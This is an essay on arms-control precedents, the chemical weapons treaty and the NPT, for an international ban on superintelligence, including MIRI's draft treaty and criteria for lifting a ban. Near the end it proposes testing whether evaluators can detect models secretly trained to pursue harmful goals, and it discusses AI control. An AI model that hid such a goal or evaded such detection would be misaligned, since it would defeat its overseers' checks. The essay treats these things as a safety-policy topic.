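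Routine inspections have become normal for the chemical industry. According to Diplomat Magazine, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year in the mid-2010s and could inspect factories in more than 80 countries. A history of the treaty, *From partial bans to total prohibition* (2025), puts the total since 1997 at more than 5,000.

Inspection coverage is thin in countries with a large chemical industry. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the yearly limit for a country is three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections a year, but one with 1,000 can receive only 20, so its average site would wait 50 years for a visit. An AI agency that tests a random sample of licensed runs should avoid a fixed maximum, because the number of runs could grow quickly.

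The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and the accused country can't vote. That country has a right and an obligation to "make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance", though it may protect unrelated secrets. These rules come close to a presumption in favour of inspection and put much of the burden of producing evidence on the accused country.

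Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for one may have to reveal what its spies know, and if inspectors find nothing, it will look foolish and may face a demand for an inspection in return. After the Salisbury attack, Britain instead invited the OPCW to take samples on British soil, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical the attacker had used. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but its record suggests that an AI treaty should rely mainly on inspections that don't require an accusation.

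Majority voting has let the convention's members act when a powerful member objected. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The following year, members of the convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures put the findings on record but didn't punish the people who ordered the attacks. Under MIRI's rules, the United States or China could have blocked both decisions.

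### Where chemicals and models differ

The largest difference is that a chemical's properties are fixed. Sarin has the same structure and effects in every laboratory, so inspectors can compare a sample with a reference. A model's abilities can change after a few days of further training, or when someone discovers a better way to prompt it, so evaluators who find no hacking ability in a model learn less than inspectors who find no sarin in a tank.

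Limits on quantity suit chips better than models. A ceiling for each country makes sense for sarin because a tonne is far more dangerous than a gram, but anyone who has one copy of a model can make a thousand more at almost no cost. Copying also makes destruction harder to verify. Inspectors can watch a factory burn a rocket's contents, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy elsewhere.

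Inspectors can also find clues to a chemical factory's purpose in its storage areas, pipes, reaction vessels and waste, and can check whether its production matches its records. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training a medical model or a hacking model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the code and data, which companies guard more closely than plant layouts.

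The convention was easier for industry to accept because chemical companies made little or no money from chemical weapons. Article XI provides for the fullest possible trade in chemicals among members for peaceful purposes, and non-members can't buy Schedule 2 chemicals from members. American manufacturers supported ratification partly to avoid losing that trade. An AI cap would restrict the regulated companies' most valuable products. Access to chips could reward countries for joining, as MIRI proposes, but it would do little to compensate a company whose business is building larger models.

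Armies had also found chemical weapons less useful than expected, especially against soldiers with protective equipment. Many governments think advanced AI could decide future wars, so they will be much more reluctant to give it up.

Finally, the convention can survive failure. Members could still investigate the attacks in Syria and Salisbury and improve the rules. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that a single violation could kill everyone, leaving no chance to respond. A record as good as the convention's would be impressive for models that could cause only limited harm, but it would not be reassuring for superintelligence.

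### What AI drafters could borrow

Of the main proposals for a layered regime, MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, takes the most from the convention, including its challenge inspections and parts of its dispute procedure. The draft gives a country five days to answer a request for clarification, half the convention's ten, because AI changes quickly. It allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country a year, a limit that the two governments could change by agreement. But it reverses the convention's voting rule by letting either government block an inspection. It would be better to let an inspection proceed unless both governments object.

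Scher and colleagues also cite the 1998 American law that implemented the convention as a precedent for making private companies obey a treaty. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An AI treaty would need to rule out such exceptions, since governments would probably claim that their most advanced data centres were vital to national security.

The Convention's practice of bringing newly listed chemicals under existing rules is also worth copying. When members added the Novichok agents, the OPCW (2020) referred governments to the existing duties for Schedule 1, such as declaring a new facility 180 days before it starts work. An AI law could likewise set out in advance what happens when an authority adds a capability to its list. But it would need a faster way to add entries. Listing the Novichok agents took 20 months. In that time, the computation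 needed for a given AI capability would fall about sixfold if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, and about twentyfold if it fell by a factor of 6. MIRI's emergency changes, which take effect at once, are better suited to AI.

The independent laboratories that analyse the OPCW's samples must also take part in regular proficiency tests to keep this role, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Similar tests for AI evaluators, with dangerous models mixed among harmless ones, would be a much stronger safeguard than letting evaluators certify themselves.

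The test of types and quantities could also solve a problem with MIRI's exceptions, which depend on a model's stated purpose. A treaty could require a model's abilities to fit that purpose. A model for reading X-rays would then lose its exception if it could also write malicious software, whatever its developer intended. The rule would do less to control general-purpose models, because almost any ability fits a purpose as broad as "assistant". For those models, the law would still need a list of forbidden abilities and a way to act on dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw.

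## The nuclear non-proliferation bargain as a template

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives up the same weapons. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep theirs. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other members, more than 180 countries, accepted a bargain:

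- **Article II:** They promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- **Article III:** They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards, meaning accounting rules and inspections, to all their nuclear material.
- **Article IV:** They keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help them develop it must do so.
- **Article VI:** Every member, including the five, promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

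The treaty forbids the bomb but permits most of the steps towards one. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel at about 4% and bomb material at about 90%, and the treaty doesn't limit the level of enrichment. A country can come very close to a weapon without breaking Article II, as long as inspectors can account for its material. MIRI's draft is stricter, because it bans large training runs whatever their purpose. Aguirre's plan is closer to the NPT, because it permits, with conditions, almost everything below a high ceiling.

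### Kilograms and deadlines

Inspectors can't measure a government's intentions, so the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20%). For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment for use in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

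The IAEA also has deadlines for detecting that a significant quantity is missing: one month for material that could go almost directly into a weapon, three months for such material inside spent fuel, and a year for material that must first be enriched further or irradiated in a reactor.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the quantities and deadlines together determine how often inspectors visit. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would need about twice as many inspections, and it is already short of money. A study published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues for cutting the quantities for weapons-usable material about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. An AI agency would also be tempted to choose thresholds that suited its budget.

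### Breakout time

A country's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. This depends on the number and quality of the country's centrifuges and on how much enriched uranium it already has. Breakout time doesn't include building the bomb itself, which could take months longer.

The early stages of uranium enrichment take most of the work. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67% uranium-235, another 179 to reach 60%, and only 4 more to reach 90%. By the standard formula, a country with uranium at 3.67% has done nearly three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and one with uranium at 60% has done about 99%.

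### Iran's approach to the line

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limits much tighter than the NPT's. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep at most 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas. That much gas contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount the IAEA associates with a bomb. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions.

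The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year and started enriching to 60% in 2021. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which is consistent with IAEA head Rafael Grossi's warning that Iran could make as many as ten bombs.

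In 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at one or two weeks. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, so it could have met its target and still been too late. In practice, inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants much more often than once a month.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The finding was not based on Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which it had declared. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. UN sanctions returned that September after Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore them.

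The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors knowing much less. Iran had declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began but have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

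A new war interrupted inspections again. IAEA (2026) reported that it stopped all field verification in Iran that February and returned only to the Bushehr power station, in June. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that by November Iran still hadn't accounted for its highly enriched uranium or let inspectors into the bombed sites. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of parliament were discussing leaving the treaty.

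### Who had to prove what

The burden of proof moved several times during the dispute:

| Step | Who had to show what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment to 60% | Iran had to declare the uranium, but the NPT didn't make it show a civilian need | Enrichment continued |
| Non-compliance finding, June 2025 | A majority of the IAEA's board had to be satisfied that Iran had breached its safeguards duties | The board found against Iran |
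| Air strikes, June 2025 | Israel and the United States didn't have to prove anything to an international body first | The attacks went ahead |
| Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | Iran's supporters had to win a vote to keep the sanctions suspended | They lost, and the sanctions returned |
| Report to the Security Council, September 2026 | Supporters of new measures need the Council's approval, with no veto | New measures are unlikely |

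Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the board can report a country without proof that it diverted nuclear material, if inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), disputes how the board has used its powers, arguing that a finding of non-compliance needs credible and verifiable evidence of a breach and that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram". Najafi also says that war has made safe access impossible, and that Iran can't be blamed for conditions its attackers created.

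The European Union makes the opposing case in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), which calls on Iran to say how much material it has and where that material is. The EU sees no credible civilian reason for so much highly enriched uranium, and cites the IAEA's view that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's argument against visits during a bombing campaign is reasonable, but it is less convincing as a reason to withhold an account of the uranium. Iran could give one without letting anybody in, though it may fear that the account would be used to choose targets.

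A better treaty would have required Iran to justify 60% enrichment before starting it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar test, which requires the types and quantities of toxic chemicals a state holds to be consistent with permitted purposes. An AI treaty could require the owner of a very large cluster to show that the cluster's size fits its declared use.

The sanctions clause is also worth copying. Under the 2015 arrangements, a complaint started a 30-day clock, after which the old sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China couldn't stop the sanctions from returning, because their opponents could veto that vote. However, both countries reject the result as invalid. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that either country can block Council action on the September 2026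 report. MIRI's draft would be stronger if a similar clause kept a pause or an emergency cut in the compute cap in force.

### The exception for peaceful explosions

Article V of the NPT requires countries to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and release natural gas. A nuclear power would supply the explosion cheaply, without charging for research, and other countries would never own the device.

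The idea of peaceful nuclear explosions failed. An American test in New Mexico in 1967 released gas that was too radioactive to sell, and the United States ended its programme a decade later. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion, which showed that the label meant little. In 1996 countries negotiated a ban on all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. The ban has never entered into force, but NPT members agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in its light, which closed the exception without amending the treaty.

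A nuclear explosive built for peaceful use can still destroy a city. MIRI's exceptions for models above the cap have the same weakness when the model is general. A custody rule like Article V's would reduce the danger. The AI treaty's agency could train a large medical model and keep its weights, and hospitals could use it over a network.

### Leaving the treaty

An NPT member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it does not need their agreement.

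North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after a dispute over inspections. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it said that it had only one day of notice left to serve and would leave almost immediately. Other members never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea kept its reactor and the spent fuel that inspectors had been monitoring, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

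*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version of MIRI's treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, is designed to prevent this. It uses the NPT's wording on extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing country must hand over or permanently disable its chipmaking equipment and every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. The other members may still attack the country later if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

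This would work best against a country with few chips and no powerful allies. If the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal and kept its data centres, the other countries could impose sanctions or attack it, despite its nuclear weapons, but neither would be likely to get the chips back. The rule also couldn't undo what the withdrawing country's engineers had learned, and it would be hard to confirm that no copies of its models remained.

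The exit terms might also discourage countries from joining. A country that signed and then left would have to give up all its chips, while one that never signed could try to keep those it had, though it couldn't buy new ones from members. Countries would more readily accept a rule that required a departing member to return only the equipment it obtained as a member. Some governments have suggested a similar rule for the NPT.

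### How quickly a data centre could break out

Under MIRI's treaty, a country could legally keep 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre to run existing models. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would perform about 10^20 useful operations a second. An illegal training run on them would pass the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and reach 10^26, a hundred times the cap, in about twelve days.

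Monthly inspections would therefore be useless. MIRI's treaty requires continuous monitoring, and slow connections between the chips would delay a violator by the time it took to rewire them. Continuous monitoring also matters because a few days of computing may leave no trace unless somebody was recording it, whereas diverted uranium leaves a gap in the accounts that inspectors can find months later.

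The computation needed for a dangerous model also keeps falling as algorithms improve, and each reduction shortens every country's breakout time, even if that country buys no more chips. By contrast, physics determines how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, so 25 kg means much the same in 2026 as it did in 1980.

### What countries would get in return

For AI, the equivalent of Article IV would be access to chips and to models already considered safe. Scher and colleagues expect security and access to AI infrastructure to attract members, with economic sanctions available if more pressure is needed.

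The offer is weaker than it looks because many countries can already buy chips and download good models, and membership would mostly protect them from losing that access. And under Article XIII of the earlier draft, a country gets access to a model it didn't train only if the owner agrees. Article IV of the NPT goes further, at least on paper, because it obliges countries to help one another and to consider the needs of poorer regions.

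A country that mainly wants AI for translation, medical advice or farming could be satisfied with this. A country such as France or India, which has AI companies of its own, would give up the chance to catch up with the leaders. For these countries, the best reason to join would be the ban itself. Most NPT members have gained less from nuclear power than from knowing that their neighbours had also given up the bomb, and a government that feared superintelligence would value the same assurance.

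### Unequal status

India has always refused to sign the NPT because it considers the treaty discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel have never joined either. More than half a century after the treaty's parties promised disarmament talks in Article VI, about 12,000 nuclear warheads remain. Inspections are also unequal, since the IAEA applies safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International reports.

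MIRI's treaty is fairer than the NPT in one important way, because the United States and China would be subject to the same cap and monitoring as everyone else. But companies could keep using models trained before the treaty took effect, so that date would divide countries much as 1 January 1967 does in the NPT. Countries that had already trained powerful models would keep their advantage, and nobody else could legally train equally powerful ones. The United States and China would also have the only votes on the council.

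Supporters can reply that an unequal treaty may still be worth having. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s, and the NPT is probably part of the reason. That is a good reason to tolerate some inequality, but AI drafters could avoid much of it by requiring the owners of the older models to sell access to every member on equal terms. They should also set dates for delivering the benefits, because Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and the nuclear powers have been able to put it off indefinitely.

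### Sharing a technology that is also dangerous

Help with peaceful nuclear technology can bring a country closer to building a weapon. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Chips sold to a member state for running medical models could likewise be used to train a dangerous model if that state left the regime or cheated.

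Providing a service is safer than providing the equipment. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station and takes it back after use, so the station doesn't depend on Iranian enrichment. Members of an AI treaty could similarly get computing time in monitored data centres abroad.

The difficulty is that such a bargain can leave countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Iran has long justified enriching its own uranium by pointing to Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company in which it invested in the 1970s but from which it never received any uranium. AI users also have reason to worry, since Anthropic took two models offline for everyone in 2026 because of an American export-control directive.

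The IAEA gives its members some protection against losing their uranium supply for political reasons. It owns a reserve in Kazakhstan, with enough low-enriched uranium for roughly one large reactor, and a member can buy from it if its supplier cuts it off on political grounds. An AI agency could hold computing capacity in several countries on similar terms, so that no single government could cut off a member that was following the rules.

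Declaring equipment may also expose it to attack. Iran's experience will make some governments reluctant to tell inspectors where their most valuable facilities are. MIRI's treaty would require governments to register their chips and would also authorise other members to bomb data centres. The treaty should forbid attacks on any declared site while inspectors have full access to it, which would give governments that comply a reason to let the inspectors stay.

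## How the prohibition would end

Most proposals to ban superintelligence would allow it to be built one day, so somebody will have to decide when. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a ban without a serious plan for approving development later. The NPT's negotiators left a similar decision for later. They agreed that the members would decide the treaty's length by majority vote after 25 years, and in 1995 the members made it permanent.

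### The conditions for lifting a ban

The shortest exit rule is in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it within months. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry.

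| Proposal | What would have to be true first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "strong public buy-in", and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues | Possibly a "years-long track record" of solving alignment problems, agreed methods, controls on misuse and a "globally-monitored AI development project" | Executive Council, unanimously |
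| ControlAI's plan | A "science and metrology of intelligence" and AI that is safe by design, after a ban meant to hold for 20 years | National legislatures at first |
| Keep the Future Human | A higher ceiling is "safe and advisable", perhaps with "provable safety guarantees" | International agency |

Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as one way to put the Statement's prohibition into practice, but their conditions for ending it don't include public support. Article XIV, which covers treaty revisions, mentions none of these conditions, so the Executive Council could end or keep the ban whether or not they had been met. The drafters add that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the ban. Each extra condition would prolong it, and governments may never fully solve a problem like unemployment.

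ControlAI's figure of 20 years would make a poor expiry date for the prohibition, because scientists might learn to control powerful AI in eight years or still be unable to after 20.

Under Aguirre's plan, raising the ceiling would leave the rest of the rules in place. A model no longer above the ceiling would move into one of the lower risk tiers, and its developer would still need a safety case if the model had two or more of the risky properties. Mistakenly raising the ceiling would therefore do less damage than mistakenly removing the only barrier. The plan is unclear about who would make the final decision, since one passage lets the agency raise the ceiling and another calls for international agreement.

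If the British and American bills passed, a later Parliament or Congress could repeal them like any other law, without needing evidence that superintelligence was safe.

### Whose agreement counts

The Statement's signatories disagree on whether its conditions could ever be met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Fry says superintelligence would by definition be a power nobody could understand or control. If Fry is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe, and the ban would be permanent. Yoshua Bengio wants AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even if someone malicious uses it, which is more than the Statement asks for.

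A rule based on scientific consensus must specify how many experts have to agree and how small a risk they must agree on. The Statement specifies neither. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction, and the other 62% put the chance lower. If a simple majority were enough and any risk under 10% counted as safe, the scientists' condition would have been met in 2023, when nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. If nine in ten had to agree, the condition would have failed by a wide margin.

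Somebody also has to choose the experts. Researchers at AI companies know the newest models best, but many own shares in their employer. University researchers are more independent but often can't examine those models. A panel could include both groups and publish their votes separately to show any large disagreement between them.

Public buy-in is just as loosely defined. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans in a Future of Life Institute poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Many of them might change their minds once scientists did agree, so the second condition may add less protection than it seems to. A poll of Americans also can't show that anyone else consents. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one signatory, argues that without a global consensus everybody would share the risks of superintelligence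 but not the benefits. That is a good reason to consult people in countries that will never build it, though consulting them would make the condition much harder to meet.

### How one government could keep the ban

A scientific consensus can survive a few dissenters, but in diplomacy consensus usually means that no member objects. In August 2022, for example, Russia alone blocked the final document of an NPT review conference.

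MIRI's draft treaty requires diplomatic consensus to lift the ban. Under Article XIV, amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council", and under Article III, if the council's members can't agree, "the proposed changes are not adopted". If the United States thought superintelligence could be built safely and China didn't, the ban would stay. Other countries can recommend an amendment, but the council doesn't have to adopt it. The council must also invite every member country to a review conference every three years, but the conference can't change the treaty.

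Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. It is a sensible default when wrongly lifting the ban could be irreversible. But a government that refuses to lift the ban doesn't have to give a reason, so one that had fallen behind in AI could keep it in place just to hold back its rival.

The draft lets the council admit more countries, and each new member would make the ban harder to end. If each member independently had an 80% chance of favouring an end to the ban, all of them would favour it 64% of the time with two members, 33% with five and 11% with ten. These figures are probably too low, because real governments would look at much of the same evidence, but the chance of agreement would still fall as members were added.

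The compute cap is easier to change than the ban. The technical agency can change the cap unless a council member uses its veto. An undecided government would therefore hold up an amendment to the ban but not an increase in the cap. The agency could raise the cap several times while Article I still prohibited superintelligence.

Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless somebody renews it, as one way to stop an international regime from entrenching itself. But if a sunset clause covered the whole treaty and renewal needed consensus, one government could end the ban by refusing. Putting expiry dates on the research restrictions and the agency's powers over scientists, which are the parts most open to abuse, but not on the ban on superintelligence, would be safer.

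The ban might also end because it had failed, with none of the conditions for lifting it met. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. Carlsmith doubts that a ban could last for decades, because many countries could develop AI, governments change, and secret research on algorithms is hard to detect.

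### Exceptions that grow and evidence that never arrives

A ban with exceptions could loosen gradually and be hard to tighten again. Suppose MIRI's technical agency approves a medical model slightly above the cap, and each later applicant asks for twice as much computation as the last one received. After ten doublings, the limit would have risen from 10^24 to about 10^27 FLOP, which is Aguirre's ceiling, without any single decision looking dramatic. A company can apply again after a refusal, but the agency can't easily take back a model that already exists.

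Supporters of the draft can reply that either government may veto an exception, and that people would turn against a ban that stopped useful medical work. The veto would probably stop an exception that favoured one country. It would be less reliable if American and Chinese companies wanted the same exception. A yearly limit on the total computation used for exceptions would be harder to weaken gradually.

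The ban could also prolong itself by stopping the research that was supposed to end it. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable. It points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and the occasional toy experiment. This objection applies especially to MIRI's first condition, a record of solved alignment problems, because the draft restricts new training methods.

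A ban that began now would leave researchers with far better models to study than they had before 2020, so the history is less discouraging than it looks. The draft also allows exceptions for safety evaluations. But researchers can only learn from today's models how those models go wrong, and the ban is about far more capable systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest a way to end the prohibition that doesn't depend on training larger models. People would use the time it provides to enhance human intelligence, and the enhanced humans would then work out how to align AI. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains. Copying a human brain into a computer could eventually produce many fast researchers, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that. Twenty years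 could easily be too short if ending the prohibition depends on this approach.

### Whether MIRI's draft has an exit plan

Readers of the draft argued online about whether it has an exit plan. One critic said it doesn't, mainly because it would slow the safety research needed to justify lifting the ban. The critic thought AI could become more capable in stages, as long as developers had credible safety cases. Those cases could rest on control, meaning measures that stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to.

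A defender answered that the draft creates a body that can change the rules, and that this body could judge safety cases once someone produced good ones. The defender said that anything more specific would be guesswork, and that people in the future would know more. The critic replied that if the body starts approving new development, the result is much the same as a staged plan. The defender largely agreed, and was puzzled that the two sides saw their plans as so different.

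Another reader objected that the paper does not clearly distinguish between needing to halt for decades and possibly needing to. Scher and colleagues do say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, and that leaders could later choose a shorter halt than the treaty allows. A different reader thought researchers who needed more computation could request it from the international body and have independent experts check the request.

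The draft has a procedure for ending the ban but no standard for deciding when to use it. The defender is right that nobody can write the final standard now. The critic's complaint about research is harder to answer, because leaving the standard to better-informed people later doesn't help if the treaty prevents the research that would inform them.

### Raising capabilities in supervised steps

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, sets out the staged alternative. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, Plan A begins with a crude emergency deal and develops into a mature regime in which each side can check that its own systems are safe without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

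Carlsmith also favours steps over a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a standard at each new level of capability, and the authorities could adjust the standard if illegal projects were catching up. Safety researchers would get better models to study and work with at every stage. Supporters of a full halt doubt that anyone could trust such models, and point out that a world able to enforce a halt could later choose to raise capabilities slowly.

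Lifting the ban in steps would leave each country with large working data centres, so something has to stop one of them from suddenly racing ahead. One deterrent would be a threat to destroy the cheater's data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that the threat would be credible. Nuclear deterrence relies on fear of retaliation to prevent an attack, but here that fear would stop China from punishing the United States for cheating, because the United States would then destroy China's data centres too. China would suffer certain and enormous economic losses, and the United States could copy its own weights and algorithms elsewhere before the attack.

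International approval of a step also risks leaks. A safety case may reveal how a model works, and Carlsmith expects governments to assume that anything they show an international body will reach their rivals. Leaked algorithms could speed up secret projects and shorten the time left for safety research. MIRI's draft would require the technical agency to pass everything it learns to the two leading countries, the United States and China, so a developer in either country that asked to go first would have to disclose its methods to its government's main rival.

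### How much risk could remain

Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-total agreement before lifting a ban, because other dangers continue in the meantime. He would continue the delay only while each year of it cut the risk by some minimum, which he puts at roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every five years. If the ban continues only while the risk falls by at least one percentage point a year, it should end after about seven years, with nearly 8% risk remaining. If the threshold is 0.1 points, the ban should last about 23 years and leave just under 0.8%. Few scientists would call the first result safe, so a government following this rule could lift the ban long before the Statement's conditions were met.

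If research stalls and the risk stays at 20% year after year, further delay brings no benefit, so the rule, oddly, is to go ahead. A government in that position should first ask whether its own restrictions caused the stall.

### A criterion that could be passed or failed

A testable criterion would name the measurement, the passing mark, the people who do the measuring and what happens afterwards. It would work best for one step at a time. For example, a treaty could let the cap rise from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP once independent evaluators had confirmed three results:

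- **Prediction.** Developers had stated in advance what their last 20 licensed models would be able to do, and none turned out to have a dangerous ability they hadn't predicted.
- **Detection.** Evaluators had picked out all 59 models that another team had secretly trained to pursue a harmful goal, from a larger set that included harmless ones. If they normally caught only 95% of such models, they would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 59.
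- **Security.** Professional attackers, working with the government's permission, had spent six months trying to steal a model's weights and failed.

Once the evaluators had certified the results, the cap would rise unless both governments objected within 90 days, so one government alone could not block a step that had passed its tests. If a later model failed, the cap would automatically return to its previous level. With two years of testing before each threefold increase, getting from MIRI's cap to Aguirre's ceiling would take seven steps and 14 years. Better algorithms would make each step larger in practice, so the agency would need to allow for them when setting its size.

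One weakness of the detection test is that a goal planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. No series of tests on weaker models can prove that a superintelligence would be safe. The last step would still need a political decision, and a treaty could require each member's legislature to vote on it. By then the legislators would at least have a record of how often the experts' earlier predictions had been right.
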